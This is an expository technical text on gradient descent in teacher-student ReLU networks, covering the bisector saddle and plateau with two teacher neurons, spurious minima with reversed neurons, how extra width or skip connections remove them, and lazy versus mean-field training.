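With a linear target there is only one line to find. If the teacher has two ReLU neurons with different directions, the student's neurons have to reach the right plane and also divide the two directions between them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, analyze the smallest example. Their teacher is

$$f^*(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v_2\cdot x),$$

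where the unit vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ form an angle $\alpha$ of at most 90 degrees. The student has the same form, with trainable weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and both output weights fixed at 1. The inputs are Gaussian. Training follows gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the population loss, and the main results concern small initial weights.

Training almost always recovers both directions, with one student neuron ending exactly at $v_1$ and the other at $v_2$. Before that, both student neurons point in the same wrong direction for a long time.

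### An easy direction and a hard one

Two perpendicular unit vectors describe the teacher's plane: the bisector $b$, which points along $v_1+v_2$, and the splitting direction $s$, which points along $v_1-v_2$. In these terms,

$$v_1=\cos\tfrac\alpha2\,b+\sin\tfrac\alpha2\,s,\qquad v_2=\cos\tfrac\alpha2\,b-\sin\tfrac\alpha2\,s.$$

Reversing the sign of $s\cdot x$ swaps the two teacher neurons and leaves their sum unchanged, so the teacher's Hermite expansion has no term of odd degree in $s\cdot x$. The bisector coordinate appears at degree 1, with coefficient $\cos(\alpha/2)$, but $s\cdot x$ first appears at degree 2, with coefficient $\sin^2(\alpha/2)/\sqrt\pi$. For perpendicular teacher neurons, the coefficients are 0.71 and 0.28.

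The information exponent measures how hard it is to find a single direction. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend it to several directions with a quantity called leap complexity. For any ordering of the terms in the target's expansion, each term has a count, which is the number of new coordinates it introduces. With Gaussian inputs, a new coordinate of degree 2 counts twice. The leap complexity is the largest count under the ordering that makes this largest count as small as possible.

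For example, suppose every input coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. The product $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ has leap 4, because its single term introduces all four coordinates at once. The sum $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ has leap 1, because each term adds only one new coordinate. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps depends on the leap in the same way that it depends on the information exponent for a single direction. They prove a version of this for a class of Gaussian targets and a modified training procedure. In one of their simulations, the target had four terms, which introduced 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. The network learned the terms in that order, and the test error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them.

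For the two-neuron teacher, Li and colleagues show that the bisector $b$ has leap 1 and the splitting direction $s$ has leap 2. Finding the bisector first does not make the splitting direction easier to find, because $s\cdot x$ never appears to the first power, even multiplied by $b\cdot x$. Whether finding one direction helps with the other also distinguishes the two targets from the giant-step experiments. In $z_1+z_2+z_1^2+z_2^2$, the second diagonal appears only as a square, so finding the first does not help. The target $z_1^2-z_2^2$ is the product of the two diagonals, so a student that has found one can find the other.

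The leap of 2 depends on the teacher's symmetry. If the two teacher neurons have different output weights, $s\cdot x$ already appears at degree 1. The two stages of training may therefore be less distinct for less symmetric teachers.

### Why both neurons turn to the bisector

Expanding the square in the population loss gives three parts:

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[f^{*2}]-\sum_j\mathbb E\big[f^*(x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[f^2].$$

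The first part is constant. The second, including its minus sign, is the correlation loss, which is proportional to the lengths of the student's weight vectors. The third involves products of two lengths, so it is negligible while the weights are small.

For a unit vector $w$ at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from the teacher neurons, the correlation with the teacher is $\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)$, where

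$$\ell(\theta)=\frac{(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta}{2\pi}.$$

This function falls from ½ at 0 degrees to 0 at 180 degrees. Suppose the teacher neurons are perpendicular. A student neuron along $v_1$ has correlation $0.50+0.16=0.66$, and one along the bisector has $0.38+0.38=0.76$. The bisector has the higher correlation because two moderate matches add up to more than a perfect match and a poor one.

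Li and colleagues prove that the bisector is the unique best direction for every angle $\alpha$ up to about 127.5 degrees. They also prove that the average of the teacher directions is the unique best direction for any number of teacher neurons with equal angles of at most 90 degrees between them.

The correlation loss is a sum of terms that each involve only one student neuron, so it can never separate the neurons. Every neuron has the same best direction wherever the others point, and a wider student would only have more neurons pointing that way. Many theoretical analyses use the correlation loss instead of the squared loss because it is simpler. It describes early training well, but here it predicts the wrong final directions.

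### The plateau

Small neurons turn quickly, because the speed at which a neuron changes direction is inversely proportional to its length. Both neurons therefore line up with the bisector before their lengths have changed much. From then on the student computes

$$f(x)=(r_1+r_2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b\cdot x),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the lengths of the two weight vectors. It behaves like a single neuron, and its combined length $r_1+r_2$ approaches the value that fits the teacher best. That value is an ordinary least-squares coefficient:

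$$r_+=\frac{\mathbb E[f^*(x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b\cdot x)]}{\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(b\cdot x)^2]}=\frac{2\,\ell(\alpha/2)}{1/2}=4\,\ell(\alpha/2).$$

For perpendicular teacher neurons, $\ell(45^\circ)\approx0.378$, so the combined length of the two student neurons is about 1.51. If the students are equally long, each has a length of about 0.76, compared with 1 for each teacher neuron.

At this point the gradient is zero and the loss is about 0.089, compared with 0.66 for a student that outputs zero. The point is a saddle, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Near it the gradient is tiny, so the loss barely changes for a while.

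### How the neurons separate

The third part of the loss contains the interaction that the correlation loss leaves out. If $\gamma$ is the angle between the two student neurons, then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[f^2]=\tfrac14(r_1^2+r_2^2)+r_1r_2\,\ell(\gamma).$$

Since $\ell$ decreases with the angle, this part is smaller when the neurons point in different directions. The neurons in effect repel each other.

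This repulsion competes with the pull toward the bisector. When the teacher neurons are perpendicular, two student neurons of equal length $r$ can separate by tilting a small angle $\phi$ from the bisector, one toward each teacher neuron. This worsens their correlation with the teacher, which adds about $0.31\,r\phi^2$ to the loss, but it also weakens their interaction with each other, which subtracts $r^2\phi^2$. Short student neurons therefore stay together, but once each is longer than about 0.31, which is 40 percent of its length at the saddle, tilting them apart reduces the loss. At the saddle, the reduction is $0.34\,\phi^2$.

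If the two neurons are exactly equal, there is nothing to push them apart. In practice they differ slightly because they started from different random weights. Near the saddle, their difference along $s$ grows exponentially at the rate

$$\mu=\frac{4\sin(\alpha/2)}{\pi\,r_+},$$

which is about 0.60 for perpendicular teacher neurons. Differences outside the teacher's plane also grow, but only half as fast, so while the difference along $s$ grows a hundredfold, they grow tenfold. Eventually the neurons are far enough apart for the loss to fall noticeably, and they continue to $v_1$ and $v_2$.

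### No spurious minima

A student can leave the bisector saddle, but it might still get stuck somewhere else. Li and colleagues rule this out by finding every point where the gradient is zero and both student weights are nonzero. Apart from swapping the two student neurons, the possibilities are:

- **The teacher itself**, $w_1=v_1$ and $w_2=v_2$, where the loss is zero.
- **Points on the bisector's line.** Both neurons can point along $b$ with combined length $r_+$, or both along $-b$ with a much smaller combined length (0.10 for perpendicular teacher neurons). They can also point in opposite directions, with the larger length along $b$ and the smaller along $-b$.
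- **Points outside the teacher's plane.** The neurons are then mirror images of each other across the plane. For perpendicular teacher neurons, each is about 0.85 long and leans 29 degrees out of the plane.

Every point except the first is a saddle with a direction of downward curvature. The proof starts by setting the gradient to zero. The resulting equations imply that the components of the two student neurons outside the teacher's plane lie on a single line. The problem therefore has at most three dimensions for any $d$, and a symmetry argument reduces it to two.

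The result settles a 2017 conjecture by Yuandong Tian for angles up to 90 degrees. With the linear target, by contrast, two student neurons could get stuck at points with no downward curvature. The result does not extend to all larger networks, since some have spurious local minima.

The classification leaves out points where a student weight is zero, because the loss is not differentiable there. Li and colleagues handle these points separately and prove that gradient flow converges to the teacher, up to a swap of the two neurons, from initial weights of any size, except for a set of probability zero. But the theorem does not bound the convergence time, and a student could in principle stay near a saddle for arbitrarily long.

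### How long the plateau lasts

For the time limit, Li and colleagues need more assumptions. Let $r_0$ be the average initial length of the student neurons and $a_0$ their initial difference along $s$. The escape time is when their combined distance from the bisector's line first reaches a small fixed value. They prove that

$$t_{\text{escape}}=\frac1\mu\log\frac{r_0^{\,\mu}}{a_0}+\text{a bounded error}.$$

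The formula combines two periods of growth. While the neurons grow from length $r_0$ to their length at the saddle, the difference along $s$ grows roughly from $a_0$ to $a_0/r_0^{\,\mu}$. It then grows exponentially at rate $\mu$ until it is large enough to count as an escape.

The theorem requires the two initial lengths to be comparable and $a_0$ to be at least of order $r_0/\sqrt d$. Both neurons must start with positive coordinates along the bisector direction, and their coordinates along $s$ must have opposite signs. A random Gaussian start satisfies these sign conditions with probability 1/8.

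The initial weights must also be small compared with $1/\sqrt d$, with an extra logarithmic factor. There is only one splitting direction but $d-2$ directions outside the teacher's plane, so at random initialization most of the difference between the neurons lies outside the plane. The difference along $s$ grows faster, and smaller initial weights give it more time to catch up.

If the entries of the initial weight vectors have standard deviation $\rho$, the formula becomes

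$$t_{\text{escape}}\approx\Big(\frac1\mu-1\Big)\log\frac1\rho+\frac12\log d+\text{constant}.$$

For perpendicular teacher neurons, making the initial weights ten times smaller adds about 1.6 units of time, and increasing the input dimension from 100 to 10,000 adds 2.3. For comparison, the combined length takes about 3 units to grow from zero to 95 percent of $r_+$.

Li and colleagues tested how training time depends on the dimension $d$, using random starts at $\rho=10^{-4}$ and five runs per setting. The escape time grew linearly with $\log d$, with fitted slopes between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the predicted ½. The remaining time until the student reached the teacher hardly depended on $d$. So far, proofs cover only a constant fraction of random starts, and none holds with high probability.

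These times assume unlimited data. With one example per step and a step size proportional to $1/d$, a time of order $\log d$ would correspond to about $d\log d$ examples. That is also the number needed to find a single direction with information exponent 2.

### The plateau in statistical physics

Physicists had described this plateau three decades earlier. In 1995, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied online training in which each example changes the weights by

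$$\Delta w_j=\frac{\eta}{d}\,\delta_j\,x,\qquad \delta_j=\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\big(f^*(x)-f(x)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Taking the inner product with $v_i$ gives the change in the overlap $R_{ji}$, which is $\frac{\eta}{d}\delta_j\,(v_i\cdot x)$. The average of this change depends only on the overlaps, for the same reason that the population loss does. When $d$ is large, a single step changes the overlaps very little, and the randomness averages out over many steps. The result is a closed set of equations:

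$$\frac{dR_{ji}}{d\tau}=\eta\,\mathbb E[\delta_j\,(v_i\cdot x)],$$

$$\frac{dQ_{jl}}{d\tau}=\eta\,\mathbb E[\delta_j\,(w_l\cdot x)+\delta_l\,(w_j\cdot x)]+\eta^2\,\mathbb E[\delta_j\delta_l].$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of examples divided by $d$. For two student neurons and two teacher neurons, seven numbers fully describe training: four student-teacher overlaps and three student-student overlaps. The $\eta^2$ term comes from the noise of single examples. Without it, the equations describe gradient flow.

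Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) later proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* that, over any fixed range of $\tau$, the equations' error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt d$. Their proof requires a smooth, bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU.

Saad and Solla used an S-shaped activation function and, in their main example, three student neurons and three perpendicular teacher neurons. All nine student-teacher overlaps first reached a plateau near a common value. According to the equations for small learning rates, this value is 0.26 and the loss there is 0.020, compared with a loss of 0.5 for a student that outputs zero. Later, each student neuron's overlap with one teacher neuron grew while its other overlaps shrank. Saad and Solla traced the plateau to an unstable fixed point of the equations and found that the plateau lasts longer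 when the initial weights are more symmetric. Similar plateaus occur with other activation functions, including quadratic ones.

Straat and Biehl (2019), in *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, solved the equations for ReLU with two student neurons and two perpendicular teacher neurons. Numerically, their plateau fits the saddle outside the teacher's plane better than the bisector saddle, which it resembles at first glance. The table compares the plateau with both saddles, using Li and colleagues' formulas for the saddles, and gives growth rates per unit of learning rate.

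| | Overlap of each student neuron with each teacher neuron | Growth rate of the difference along $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bisector saddle | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Saddle outside the plane | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Plateau found by Straat and Biehl | about 0.52 | 0.24 |

The initialization is a likely reason. Straat and Biehl started with student neurons about 0.45 and 0.55 long, at right angles to each other and almost perpendicular to the teacher's plane. At those lengths the repulsion is already strong, so the neurons probably never collapsed onto a common direction. Two student networks can therefore pass through plateaus with nearly the same student-teacher overlaps while their neurons are arranged differently. The student neurons are parallel at the bisector saddle and about 58 degrees apart at the other saddle, so the overlap between them distinguishes the two cases.

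### Reading the neurons too early

Suppose someone trains the student from small weights, sees the loss level off and examines the neurons. For perpendicular teacher neurons, the measurements would be:

| | On the plateau | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Population loss | 0.089 | 0 |
| Cosines of the first student neuron with $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 0 |
| Cosines of the second student neuron with $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0 and 1 |
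| Cosine between the two student neurons | 1 | 0 |
| Share of each neuron's length in the teacher's plane | 1 | 1 |

Both student neurons point along the bisector, 45 degrees from the nearest teacher neuron. Since the loss has fallen by 87 percent and stopped improving, the observer could reasonably think that training is over. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the target has a single feature, along the bisector, and that the student has learned it twice. An observer who knew the teacher's plane would find both student neurons entirely inside it, although together they cover only one of its two dimensions.

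On the plateau, the student's output does not depend on $s\cdot x$, so the gradient outer product, which is computed from the student's function rather than its weights, also gives only the bisector. With the linear target, that matrix gave the right direction even when every neuron pointed in the wrong direction, because the student had already fitted the function.

The observer might also merge the two neurons, which look like duplicates, into one whose weights are their sum. This would leave the output unchanged, but further training could no longer find the teacher's directions, because a single neuron of length $r_+$ along the bisector is already the best fit for a student of width one.

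The loss is a poor sign that the neurons are about to separate. When each has tilted by 5.7 degrees, the loss has fallen only from about 0.089 to 0.085. The angle between the neurons is a much clearer sign, since it is already more than 11 degrees.

The student's errors contain evidence of the missing direction even earlier. The teacher's degree-2 term in $s\cdot x$ (coefficient 0.28) is still entirely in the errors, and a quadratic regression of the errors on the inputs would find it with enough data. A linear regression finds nothing along $s$, because the teacher has no linear term there.

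## Many orthogonal teacher neurons and a student of equal or slightly larger width

With two teacher neurons at most 90 degrees apart, a student of the same width has no spurious local minimum. Now suppose the teacher has $M$ perpendicular neurons, every output weight in both networks is fixed at 1, and the inputs are Gaussian. Starting at $M=6$, a student with $M$ neurons can settle at a spurious minimum where most of its neurons lie near teacher directions and one or more point the wrong way. Adding one or two student neurons makes this much rarer for the teacher sizes tested so far.

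### For this teacher, a perfect fit means recovery

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that a student of any width has zero loss only if every nonzero weight vector is a positive multiple of a teacher direction and the multiples of each teacher direction add up to 1.

As with the linear target, the absolute-value and linear parts of the two networks must match separately. With positive output weights, matching the absolute-value parts requires the student's weight vectors to lie on the teacher's lines, with a total length of 1 on each. Suppose a share $q_i$ of the length on line $i$ points along $-v_i$ instead of $v_i$. The linear parts of the two networks then differ by $\sum_i q_i\,v_i\cdot x$. Perpendicular vectors, unlike those in the 120-degree example, cannot cancel each other, so this difference is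 zero only if every $q_i$ is zero.

Recovery therefore depends entirely on whether training reaches zero loss.

### How often training gets stuck

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that spurious minima exist for students and teachers of equal width from 6 to 20. They had no formula for these points, so they ran gradient descent until it stalled and then had a computer check the neighborhood. At distance $t$ from the candidate $w$, in the direction of any unit vector $u$,

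$$L(w+tu)\ \ge\ L(w)-\epsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the length of the gradient, $\lambda$ the smallest curvature and $B$ a bound on the third derivative. If $\epsilon$ is tiny and $\lambda$ is not, the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the candidate than at its center, so the sphere must enclose a local minimum. The computer used exact arithmetic to exclude rounding errors. The same minima exist in any larger input space. They also exist for nearly all randomly chosen teachers if the input dimension is high enough, because random directions are then almost perpendicular.

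Safran and Shamir also measured how often training ends at such points, with 1,000 random starts per setting:

| Teacher neurons | Stuck runs, equal width | Stuck runs, one extra student neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

Every run fit the teacher when the teacher had fewer than six neurons. When the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher, no run got stuck at any student width up to 20.

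Stuck students still predict the labels well. With six neurons, the loss at the minimum is 0.025, which leaves 2.5 percent of the labels' variance unexplained. With 20 neurons, the average stuck student leaves only about 1 percent unexplained. Larger students get stuck more often, and this is harder to detect from the loss because they leave less of the variance unexplained.

### One reversed neuron and five that compensate

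All three stuck runs with six neurons ended at the same configuration, up to relabeling. With the teacher directions as coordinate axes, its first two weight vectors are

$$w_1=(-0.60,\ 0.22,\ 0.22,\ 0.22,\ 0.22,\ 0.22),$$

$$w_2=(0.31,\ 0.99,\ -0.05,\ -0.05,\ -0.05,\ -0.05).$$

Neurons 3 to 6 have the same form as $w_2$, with the 0.99 in each neuron's own position. The student has approximately recovered five teacher directions, with neurons 2 to 6 each 18 degrees from theirs. It has not recovered $v_1$, since neuron 1 is 140 degrees from $v_1$ and no other neuron is within 70 degrees of it.

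Neuron 1 does not turn around because the other five neurons can compensate for its reversed direction. A neuron along $-v_1$ differs from the correct one only by the linear term $v_1\cdot x$, which the others can supply by leaning slightly toward $v_1$. Their first coordinates add up to 1.54, which more than offsets neuron 1's $-0.60$, and the six weight vectors sum to $(0.94, 1.01, \dots, 1.01)$, close to the teacher's sum of $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Leaning also creates unwanted quadratic terms that mix $v_1$ with the other directions, but neuron 1's tilt toward those directions cancels most of them.

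The student therefore almost matches the teacher at degrees 0, 1 and 2 of the Hermite expansion, which account for only about 11 percent of the remaining loss. The rest comes from degree 4 and above, where the terms could distinguish individual neurons but ReLU's coefficients are small.

Huang and colleagues describe the same compensation in larger networks, where the aligned neurons adjust until they offset the reversed ones and the gradient is zero, which keeps the reversed neurons from flipping back. In a larger network, more neurons contribute to this correction, so each has to adjust less. This plausibly explains why the minima first appear at six neurons and quickly become common in larger networks.

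Experiments with other activation functions roughly test this explanation. Reversing a neuron with an S-shaped, odd activation flips the sign of its whole output, which a linear term cannot correct. In a few runs with 12 neurons and such an activation, Huang and colleagues found local minima but no reversed neurons. Leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, did produce reversed neurons. Both tests used a form of gradient descent that keeps the length of each weight vector fixed.

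Someone without access to the teacher would see little sign of the problem. In the six-neuron minimum, the student's neurons together explain 97.5 percent of the variance, and the cosine between any two of them is within about 0.01 of zero, as it would be if they matched the teacher's perpendicular neurons. The only irregularity in the weights is that neuron 1 has length 0.78 and the others 1.04.

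### Families of minima

The weights in this example repeat because the teacher neurons are interchangeable. Permuting the teacher directions and the student neurons in the same way leaves the loss unchanged. All 720 such permutations of six neurons leave a perfect fit unchanged, and the 120 that keep neuron 1 in place also leave the spurious minimum unchanged. In 2019 Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field used group theory to show that spurious minima typically keep much of the symmetry of the perfect fit, a pattern they called the principle of least symmetry breaking. This symmetry considerably simplifies the search for minima because it reduces the number of distinct weights, from 36 to five in the six-neuron example.

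Huang and colleagues build on this to sort the minima into families by the number of reversed neurons. For students and teachers of equal width, they assume that all reversed neurons are alike and all aligned neurons are alike. The overlaps then take at most 11 different values, whatever the size of the network, and setting the gradient to zero gives 11 equations for them. Each solution gives a predicted loss. In simulations, the final losses clustered at the predicted values. The clusters were wider but still recognizable when the teacher directions were random vectors in 196 to 784 dimensions, and so only approximately perpendicular.

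For 17 teacher neurons and 10,000 random starts, Huang and colleagues report these outcomes:

| Reversed neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Not listed | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

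The last row is the remainder, which probably includes both families with five or more reversed neurons (these exist for 18 student neurons) and runs that had not settled.

At equal width, 87 percent of runs fail to reach the global minimum. But the average student has only about two reversed neurons, so it has neurons near about 15 of the 17 teacher directions. Training the output weights as well does not help at this width, since only 13.24 percent of those runs reached the global minimum.

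### How an extra neuron turns a minimum into a saddle

If one neuron $w_i$ of a student at a spurious minimum is split into two parallel neurons, $\alpha w_i$ and $(1-\alpha)w_i$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the student's function does not change and the gradient remains zero. But the two parts can now move in opposite directions, to $\alpha w_i+tu$ and $(1-\alpha)w_i-tu$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $w_i$.

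Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ is never less than $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$, this movement can only add to the student's output. It does so near the original neuron's crease, where $w_i\cdot x=0$. For small $t$ the loss changes by

$$\Delta L\approx\frac{t^2}{2}\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac1{1-\alpha}\Big)\,\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-f^*(x))\,(u\cdot x)^2\,\delta(w_i\cdot x)\big],$$

where the delta function restricts the average to inputs on the crease. If the student's output is too low there on average, with inputs weighted by $(u\cdot x)^2$, moving the two parts away from each other lowers the loss. The old minimum has become a saddle.

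Safran and colleagues prove that every spurious minimum of a student no wider than the teacher has at least one neuron with this property, provided that the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most $M$. They could not prove that every minimum meets this condition, but all the minima they found at widths from 6 to 100 did, and splitting any neuron at any of these minima produced a saddle. In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to 5.98.

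This argument covers only the points that splitting creates. Safran and colleagues note that a wider student could also have new minima, and Huang and colleagues found some. With 17 teacher neurons and 18 student neurons, the family with one reversed neuron disappears from both the solutions of their equations and the simulations. Families with two or more reversed neurons remain, and the extra neuron in these has substantial weights, so they are not old minima with an unused neuron attached.

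Zimmermann and colleagues prove that when a student's output weights can take either sign and the input has at least three dimensions, any local minimum at which some neuron contributes nothing is a perfect fit. Every neuron therefore contributes to the student's output at a spurious minimum.

Whether a student with one extra neuron can still miss a single teacher direction seems to depend on the size of the teacher. Safran and Shamir's smallest proved case with an extra neuron has eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons. Seven student neurons lie within 14 degrees of seven teacher directions. The other two have lengths of only 0.38 and 0.52 and point about 120 and 160 degrees away from the eighth teacher direction. Only one run in 1,000 ended at this solution.

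### Why the counts for wider students disagree

Huang and colleagues give different success rates elsewhere in the same paper. A comparison of training methods and a separate table of outcomes by network size both cover 17 teacher neurons:

| Source of the count | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of minima | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| Comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
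| Outcomes by network size | 13.18% | 57.50% | not given |

The differences at 18 and 19 student neurons are too large to be due to chance, because the standard error for 10,000 runs is at most half a percentage point. Huang and colleagues do not explain these differences. The counts agree at equal width, so the most likely cause is that some runs with wider students stopped before converging. In the table of outcomes by network size, 5.62 percent of runs with 18 student neurons had not settled at any minimum, compared with 0.03 percent of runs with 17.

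The results of Safran and colleagues may explain why wider students take longer to converge. At equal width, the loss curves upward in every direction around a perfect fit, with curvature of at least 0.09, so gradient descent closes in on the fit at a geometric rate. In a wider student, two neurons can share a teacher direction and tilt to opposite sides of it with almost no increase in loss, as in the linear case. Safran and colleagues prove that the loss is then not convex near a typical fit, and that it also does not satisfy two weaker conditions often used to guarantee fast convergence. Whether a slow run counts as a success can depend on when the experimenter stops it and how small a loss they require.

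For 19 student neurons, 99.63 percent is more credible than 77.50 percent. Safran and Shamir saw no stuck runs in 1,000 at these widths, and Huang and colleagues report 99.48 percent when the output weights are also trained. The rate for 18 student neurons is less certain, because Safran and Shamir found 21 percent of runs stuck, while Huang and colleagues' table of outcomes by network size shows 37 percent. In every version of the count, the share of runs that don't get stuck rises with width.

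### A minimum that survives at every width

Adding neurons to the student does not always remove the spurious minima. Zimmermann and colleagues show this with a teacher of three neurons, whose directions lie in a plane at 0, 150 and 240 degrees and whose output weights are all 1. In two input dimensions, every student with three or more neurons has a spurious local minimum with positive output weights.

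At width three, the minimum is as follows. The contribution is the length of the input weights times the output weight.

| Student direction | Contribution | Angle to nearest teacher direction | Nearest reversed teacher direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320° | 1.00 | 40° | 330° |
| 190° | 1.39 | 40° | 180° |
| 65° | 0.60 | 65° | 60° |

Each of the three student neurons points almost exactly opposite a teacher neuron. This case is close to the 120-degree example, but the teacher directions sum to a vector of length 0.52 instead of zero. The nearly reversed student is therefore left with a loss of about 0.004, or 1.7 percent of the variance.

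Zimmermann and colleagues extend the minimum to larger widths by replacing the third neuron with any number of parallel copies that divide its contribution among them. The formula for splitting a neuron shows why the result is still a minimum. Moving the copies apart adds output near their crease, where the student's output is already too high on average, so the loss rises.

AI systems did much of the proof search, and the proof assistant Lean checked the results. The proof uses a small gradient and positive curvature to show that a minimum lies in a tiny region, a strategy similar to Safran and Shamir's. The loss there cannot be zero because the teacher has a crease where no student neuron has one.

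The theorem proves that the minimum exists but does not establish how often training ends there. Still, any guarantee of convergence for very wide students of this kind must depend on the initial weights, because a student that starts at the minimum stays there at any width.

### Adding a linear skip connection

Reversed neurons are wrong only in their linear part, so an obvious remedy is to add a trainable linear term to the student's output, as in the network of Zhou and Ge. This linear skip connection carries the input past the hidden layer, so the other neurons no longer have to compensate for the linear error.

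Zimmermann and colleagues prove that this removes the spurious minima when the teacher directions lie in a plane. If the teacher's output weights are positive and the student is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights fits the teacher perfectly. The result includes the three-neuron teacher whose spurious minimum otherwise persists at every student width.

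Once the linear part is dealt with, only the neurons' lines matter. The proof shows that at a spurious minimum the student's lines and the teacher's lines would have to alternate around the circle, one for one. This is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. For a student of equal width, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction in which the loss curves downward.

With a skip connection, however, a perfect fit recovers the teacher directions only up to sign. For example, a student could fit six perpendicular teacher neurons with neuron 1 exactly along $-v_1$. The theorem does not cover this teacher, because its neurons do not lie in a plane, and nobody has proved that all spurious minima disappear for it. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that they do for teachers with positive output weights in any number of dimensions.

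### The subspace and the number of distinct directions

A student can recover the right subspace even at a spurious minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that at every local minimum with non-negative student output weights, each active neuron lies in the span of the teacher directions. This holds in any dimension, with or without a skip connection, and whatever the signs of the teacher's output weights.

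The proof considers slightly enlarging the components of the weight vectors that lie outside the span. At a local minimum, the loss would have to be flat to second order along this change, which would require the student's average squared output to stay constant to first order. But ReLU is convex, so the average squared output increases, which is a contradiction.

For the six-neuron minimum in a larger input space, a measure of subspace recovery would therefore give a perfect score, although no neuron is near $v_1$. The result depends on the condition on the output weights, since the 60-degree student of the linear target uses negative output weights to fit perfectly with neurons outside the subspace. The result also does not cover a student at a saddle, and the two-neuron landscape contains saddles outside the teacher's plane.

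Zimmermann and colleagues also show that, in two input dimensions, a student has at most $2M$ distinct directions if the gradient is zero and all student output weights are positive, where $M$ is the number of teacher neurons. With a three-neuron teacher, a student with 1,000 neurons therefore has at most six distinct directions, and its remaining neurons repeat these directions.

The limit is attained for every odd $M \geq 3$. In one construction, the teacher directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and each teacher neuron has output weight 2. The student has one neuron along each teacher direction and one opposite it, all with output weight 1. The two networks differ only by the linear term $\sum_i v_i\cdot x$, which is zero because the teacher directions sum to zero, so the student fits perfectly. With $M=3$ this is the 120-degree teacher again, and half of the student's six directions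 are wrong. The number of distinct directions in such a student gives a lower limit on the number of teacher neurons, here three, but does not show which of the six directions belong to the teacher.

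## Much wider students, with and without weight decay

For teachers with up to 20 perpendicular neurons, one or two extra student neurons were enough to avoid most spurious minima. A student with hundreds or thousands of neurons has a further advantage if the input has few dimensions, because some of its neurons probably start close to each teacher direction. But a very wide student can also fit the labels while its neurons hardly move, in which case it recovers none of the teacher directions. The initial weights and the scaling of the output, along with width, determine which of these happens.

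### Lazy and mean-field training

As with the linear target, call $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$ the mass of neuron $j$. Let $S$ be the student's total initial mass and $S^*$ the total mass of the teacher. Suppose positive and negative neurons cancel at the start, so that the initial output is small. If training then moves every neuron by a fraction $q$ of its length, and all these movements push the output the right way, the output changes by about $qS$. Fitting the teacher therefore takes movements of about

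$$q\approx\frac{S^*}{S}.$$

If a student has $K=10{,}000$ neurons, the teacher has $S^*=1$, and each student neuron has mass $1/\sqrt K$, roughly as in common default initializations, then $S=100$. Each neuron has to move by only 1 percent of its length, which turns it by about half a degree. If each neuron has mass $1/K$ instead, then $S=1$ and each neuron has to move by about its own length.

Researchers call the first case the lazy regime. Because the neurons barely turn, training amounts to linear regression on features fixed by the random initialization. Theorists analyze it with the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. A lazy student can reach zero training loss, but it recovers neither the teacher's directions nor the subspace they span.

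The case with mass $1/K$ is called the mean-field regime, after the physics method of describing many particles by their distribution. Zhou, Ge and Jin illustrate both regimes with 20 student neurons and three teacher neurons in two dimensions. The student neurons end close to where they started in the lazy regime and on the teacher directions in the mean-field regime.

In the experiments with the linear target, changing only the initial mass at a fixed width of 16 changed the typical largest angle from 0.2 to 44 degrees, so width is not the deciding factor there either. The 44-degree angle came from an initial mass equal to the target's slope $\beta$. Neurons have to travel at that mass, so being outside the lazy regime does not guarantee alignment.

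### Why covering every direction helps

Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, explain why very wide mean-field students tend to avoid spurious minima. They divide the output by the width, so the student is an average over its neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

As $K$ grows, only the distribution of the neurons matters. The loss is a convex function of this distribution, so it has no spurious minima over distributions. But gradient descent can still get stuck, because it only moves and resizes existing neurons and cannot add new ones where they would lower the loss.

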